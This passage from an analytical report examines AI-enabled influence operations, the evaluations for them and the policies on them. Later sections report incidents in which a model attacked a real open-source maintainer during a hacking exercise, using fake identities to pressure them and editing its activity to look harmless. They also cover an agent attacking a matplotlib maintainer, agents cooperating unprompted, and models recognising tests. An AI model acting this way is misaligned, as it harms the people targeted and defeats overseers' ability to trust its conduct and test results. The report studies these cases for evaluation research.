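California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is much narrower. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model must also have helped with weapons of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. An ordinary influence operation meets neither condition. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which would cover such an operation only if they define harm more broadly than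 California does.

The timing suggests that companies put manipulation back into their policies because of European rules rather than new evidence about models. Microsoft attributes its update to the EU Code and the Californian and New York laws, and only the Code clearly names manipulation.

| Body | Dangerous level | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests | Forum comparisons, MakeMePay, MakeMeSay | No further development if still critical after safeguards |
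| OpenAI, since May 2026 | None set | None specified | Monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind | Could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | Study with real people, simulated conversations | Safety case and review before release |
| Microsoft | None set yet | Still in research | Not yet specified |
| xAI | None given for Grok 4.20 | MakeMeSay | Not specified in the card |
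| EU Code | Signatories decide | Signatories choose | Signatories must keep the risk acceptable |

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

The main argument for monitoring is that the harm depends on more than the model. An operator also needs accounts, an audience and good timing, which a developer can't test for in advance. The "Fish Food" tweets all came from one prompt but got very different numbers of views, which a test of the model couldn't have predicted. Monitoring can also reveal who is asking for the text and what they plan to do with it, which often matters more than the quality of the text.

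Another reason to rely on monitoring is that the tests are poor. MakeMeSay measures the wrong skill, Google DeepMind's study could miss moderate improvements, and Anthropic's simulated campaign became saturated within weeks. Delaying a release because of such results might not protect anyone.

Monitoring works only on models the developer hosts, so if a company plans to publish a model's weights, any useful test has to happen before release. Even with a hosted model, monitoring usually finds an operation after it has started. Monitoring also works better if the developer knows what to look for. If a test shows that a new model can manage a hundred accounts but still needs a person to recover from bans, investigators know which customers to watch.

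The two sides are also partly talking about different dangers. Mowshowitz defends the old category by pointing to its critical level, which covers a model that could convince almost anyone of anything. Monitoring would be a poor defence against such a model, since the model might also persuade the people meant to stop it. OpenAI's argument is more convincing for operations like those in the threat reports, which are common, mostly ineffective and fairly easy to shut down. The danger from current models is much closer to the second kind, since their effects on attitudes are modest and mostly temporary.

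Ordinary influence operations probably don't belong in the same category as biological weapons, but they are still worth testing for. A developer could run a campaign simulation and a study on real people for each major model, publish the results, and respond to a high score with closer monitoring instead of a delayed release. Google DeepMind's tracked levels would suit this well if the company added one for manipulation. The same score should count for more if the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

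## Which stages and harms do the tests leave out?

No evaluation has followed a campaign through all six stages with real people as the audience. The table shows what five of the main evaluations measured.

| Stage | Anthropic's simulated campaign | *IO Factory* | DisElect refusal test | Persuasion experiments (Hackenburg and colleagues) | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and audience research | In simulation | In simulation | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
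| Segmentation | In simulation | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Accounts and personas | In simulation | In simulation | Only as refusal | Not measured | On people |
| Message writing and tailoring | In simulation | In simulation | Only as refusal | On people | On people |
| Delivery and amplification | In simulation | In simulation | Only as refusal | Not measured | Not measured |
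| Measurement and adjustment | In simulation | In simulation | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The first two columns look more complete than they are because neither Anthropic nor *IO Factory* reports results for individual stages. Anthropic publishes one score per scenario, and *IO Factory* reports how far a whole campaign moved simulated opinion. Only three of the 30 cells involve real people, and all three concern personas or messages.

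The gaps have different causes. Testing accounts and message delivery on the public means deceiving people who haven't agreed to it. Audience segmentation has no known correct answers to score a model against. A plan is hard to judge unless somebody carries it out.

Measurement and adjustment would be the easiest gap to fill. Researchers could show a first round of messages to volunteers, give the results to a model and ask it to write a second round. Another copy of the model would get the same results with the labels shuffled. If the copy with the true results writes more persuasive messages, it has learned from those results. Detecting a 2-point advantage would take about 900 people per group, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points.

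### Images, voice and video

Nearly all of this evidence is about text. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. DisElect tests whether models will produce false claims about voting, but only in writing.

Video may matter more for false evidence than for arguments. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Wittenberg and colleagues found that Americans were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read about it, but video had a much smaller advantage over text in changing their attitudes. So the tram company would probably gain little by turning its posts about roadworks into videos, while a forged video of the mayor admitting to a bribe could do much more damage.

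Models might have a smaller lead over people on the phone, though they could still make thousands of calls at once. Their lead over elite debaters depended on writing more and faster, and people speak much faster than they type.

### Other languages and small contests

Most of the large persuasion experiments used English speakers and national issues, while real operations also target speakers of other languages and cover other kinds of issues. The French agency in Anthropic's threat report designed each of its fake news sites to look like an independent local publication and aimed them at audiences on six continents. According to Shivam's *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams*, 318 of the agency's articles were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and they largely supported the government's position on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda.

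English results could be wrong in either direction for other languages, where fakes may be easier to spot but refusals may also be weaker.

Changing the result of a small vote costs less. Suppose 8,000 people vote on the tram and it wins by 51% to 49%. The margin is 160 votes, so the result would be reversed if 81 people changed sides. At the $48 to $74 per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated for chatbots, this would cost between $3,900 and $6,000. Reversing the same percentage result in a country with 40 million voters would cost $19 million to $30 million. The estimate makes favorable assumptions about how well chatbots work outside experiments, and the company would still have to persuade the same share of voters. But a local vote may have no pollsters and few reporters, so the campaign might go unnoticed.

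### Teams of people and models

Anthropic's simulation tests a model alone, while every operation in its threat report combined a model with people. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to hurt performance on tasks that involved making decisions and improve it on tasks that involved creating something.

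If this holds for influence operations, a person would help the model write but might worsen its choice of targets. The GPT-3 propaganda experiment fits the first prediction, since editing by a fluent English speaker made the articles more persuasive. A tester could run the same simulated campaign with people alone, a model alone and both together. The comparison would need experienced operators as well as amateurs, because amateurs are more likely to overrule good advice.

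### Getting real people to carry the message

An operator can get real people to spread a message instead of using fake accounts. In September 2024, American prosecutors alleged that two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had secretly channelled nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee that paid popular commentators for videos. Several of the commentators said they hadn't known where the money came from.

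Real outlets can do this too. The Insider's *Claude использовали для выпуска материалов Russia Today, Sputnik и РИА «Новости»* reports that a former chief editor of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to rework local news for Russian state media, and that other Russian and Moldovan outlets then passed the material on. Anthropic assessed that this made one source look like several independent ones.

Real messengers bring their own audience, and a platform can't remove them for being fake. For the "Fish Food" tweets, follower numbers seemed to matter more than wording. Models have persuaded volunteers to sign petitions, donate and install an app, but none of those experiments tested whether a model could get somebody to pass a message on to friends. Researchers could test this within a closed group of volunteers by counting how many forward the message and how many recipients believe it.

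### Text planted for chatbots

Some operations may write mainly for AI systems. The Pravda network is a large group of websites republishing Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, apparently with few human readers. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's real audience was AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Planted text could influence a chatbot's answers by entering the model's training data or by appearing in the chatbot's web search results.

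NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network in March 2025, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. By contrast, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reported that 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly with a warning. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite such sites when a topic has little reliable coverage, not because grooming has succeeded.

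The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts were leading or came from a user who wanted to spread those claims. Its figure is a better measure of the worst case than of what an ordinary user would see.

Missing sources are the more convincing explanation for most questions, but that isn't entirely reassuring. Small towns have many gaps in their sources, and a resident who asks about the tram gets the same false answer whether the company meant to fool the chatbot or only filled a gap.

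Neither audit can show how much difference the planted pages made, because neither compared the same chatbot with and without them. A tester could do this by adding the pages to a private copy of a search index for half of the runs, then comparing how often the chatbot repeats the claims in each half.

### Slow effects on trust

A campaign can fail to persuade anyone and still make people trust each other less. Suppose each campaign permanently lowers trust in local news by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment on one campaign would need about 88,000 people per group to detect the drop. Twenty such campaigns would lower trust by 4 points, which a study could detect with about 220 people per group. But by then everyone would have lived through the campaigns, so the study would have no comparison group.

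No one knows whether real operations have such an effect. Trust in news also falls for reasons unrelated to fake accounts. There is better evidence that doubt helps dishonest politicians. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found that politicians could regain some support by dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. If fake video becomes more convincing, it might work for scandals caught on video too.

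The best available design is probably a panel study that follows the same people for years in places with different exposure to influence operations. It would give weaker evidence than an experiment, since the places would also differ in other ways.

### A forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, predict a threat that would involve several of these untested stages and harms. They expect swarms of AI agents that work together and adapt by imitating how people behave in groups, and they warn that AI could manipulate beliefs across whole populations. They add that the ultimate impact of swarms "is not predetermined".

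This forecast is more plausible in its technical claims than in its political ones. Simulated agents already amplify their teammates with little instruction. To threaten democracy, the swarm would also have to reach many people, avoid removal and change minds for long enough to matter. The evidence on each of these is either weak or suggests that the operator would struggle. In one simulation, spreading the same number of posts over four accounts instead of one made no clear difference.

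Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that false content is already plentiful and that few people want it, which limits its influence, so producing more should change little. This is a good argument against fears about volume, but it is weaker against agents that join existing conversations, because people don't have to go looking for them.

In the operations that developers have documented, people still chose the goals and mostly controlled the accounts. This doesn't refute the forecast, because developers see only some operations. The first strong evidence for the forecast would be a network whose accounts changed strategy in response to the public without a person telling them to.

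### Influence that nobody ordered

In the campaign simulations and refusal tests, somebody asks the model to influence people. A model may also start doing this by itself because it helps with another task.

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 wrongly treated a real open-source project as a way to complete the exercise, and tried to add malicious code to it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the model, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

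Without being asked to run an influence operation, the model went through most of the stages of one: audience research, personas, messages, amplification and adjustment. It skipped segmentation, which is of little use against a handful of targets. The episode shows a willingness to deceive that a refusal test would miss, because the exercise was legitimate and gave the model no reason to refuse. It isn't evidence of great skill, since the maintainer wasn't fooled.

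AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people or organisations. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI saw similar behaviour in runs without the mistake, so the mistake can't fully explain it.

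The two organisations explain the behaviour differently. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", but said the model was pursuing its assigned task throughout and had no goals of its own. Anthropic replayed the incident without real internet access. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers had edited its notes to warn that it might harm real people. When researchers made a similar edit after the attack had begun, the model stopped in only 5% of replays, which Anthropic attributes to "momentum".

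AISI suspects the model of "motivated reasoning". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's replays, the model often kept attacking in situations where, when asked separately, it answered that the attack would harm a real person. Its bad arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, never that the maintainer was real. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that has already taken many steps in a plan may be quicker to accept poor reasons for continuing.

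One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. This is a small, unplanned example of the cooperation that Schroeder and colleagues predict.

Something similar has happened outside a test. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent was trying to force the maintainer to change their mind.

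Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. They recorded whether each model created a fake identity, tried to influence a human reviewer, and tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 got as far as trying to deliver the code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. All the exercises were about hacking, so these rates don't show how often a model would deceive people during ordinary work.

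In an influence test, an honest residents' group could ask a model to collect 100 signatures against a tram line from simulated residents, most of whom don't want to sign. The tester would see whether the model reports that it fell short, invents signatures or creates fake neighbours to pressure the residents.

### When a model recognises the test

A model's score can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. It may do things it would avoid with real people because it detects that these ones are simulated, which makes it look worse than it is. It may also look better than it is if it detects that its conduct is being checked and behaves unusually well.

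Both problems appeared in AISI's exercises. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. Newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests.

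Recognising tests could greatly inflate a model's score on a refusal test. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a model recognises 70% of test conversations and always responds appropriately in those, but responds appropriately in only 70% of the rest. It would score 91%, about what the newest Claude models score in Anthropic's test conversations about influence operations. With real operators, whose conversations are not tests, it would respond appropriately 70% of the time.

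A model that recognizes it is being tested could also score higher or lower on capability than it otherwise would. No published influence test seems to have checked for these effects, though recognition has spoiled other tests. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had often written that it was being tested.

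Bad results can still matter when a model seems to be play-acting. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated and carried on. AISI recommends counting misconduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are fake.

Testers could check whether recognising a test changes a model's score by running the same influence campaign in two versions, one with obviously artificial accounts and one with realistic posts and profiles. After each run, they would ask the model whether it had been in a test. If it recognises the artificial version much more often but scores about the same in both, recognition probably isn't affecting the score. If the scores differ, the one from the realistic version is more reliable, although it will still be misleading if the model recognises that version too.
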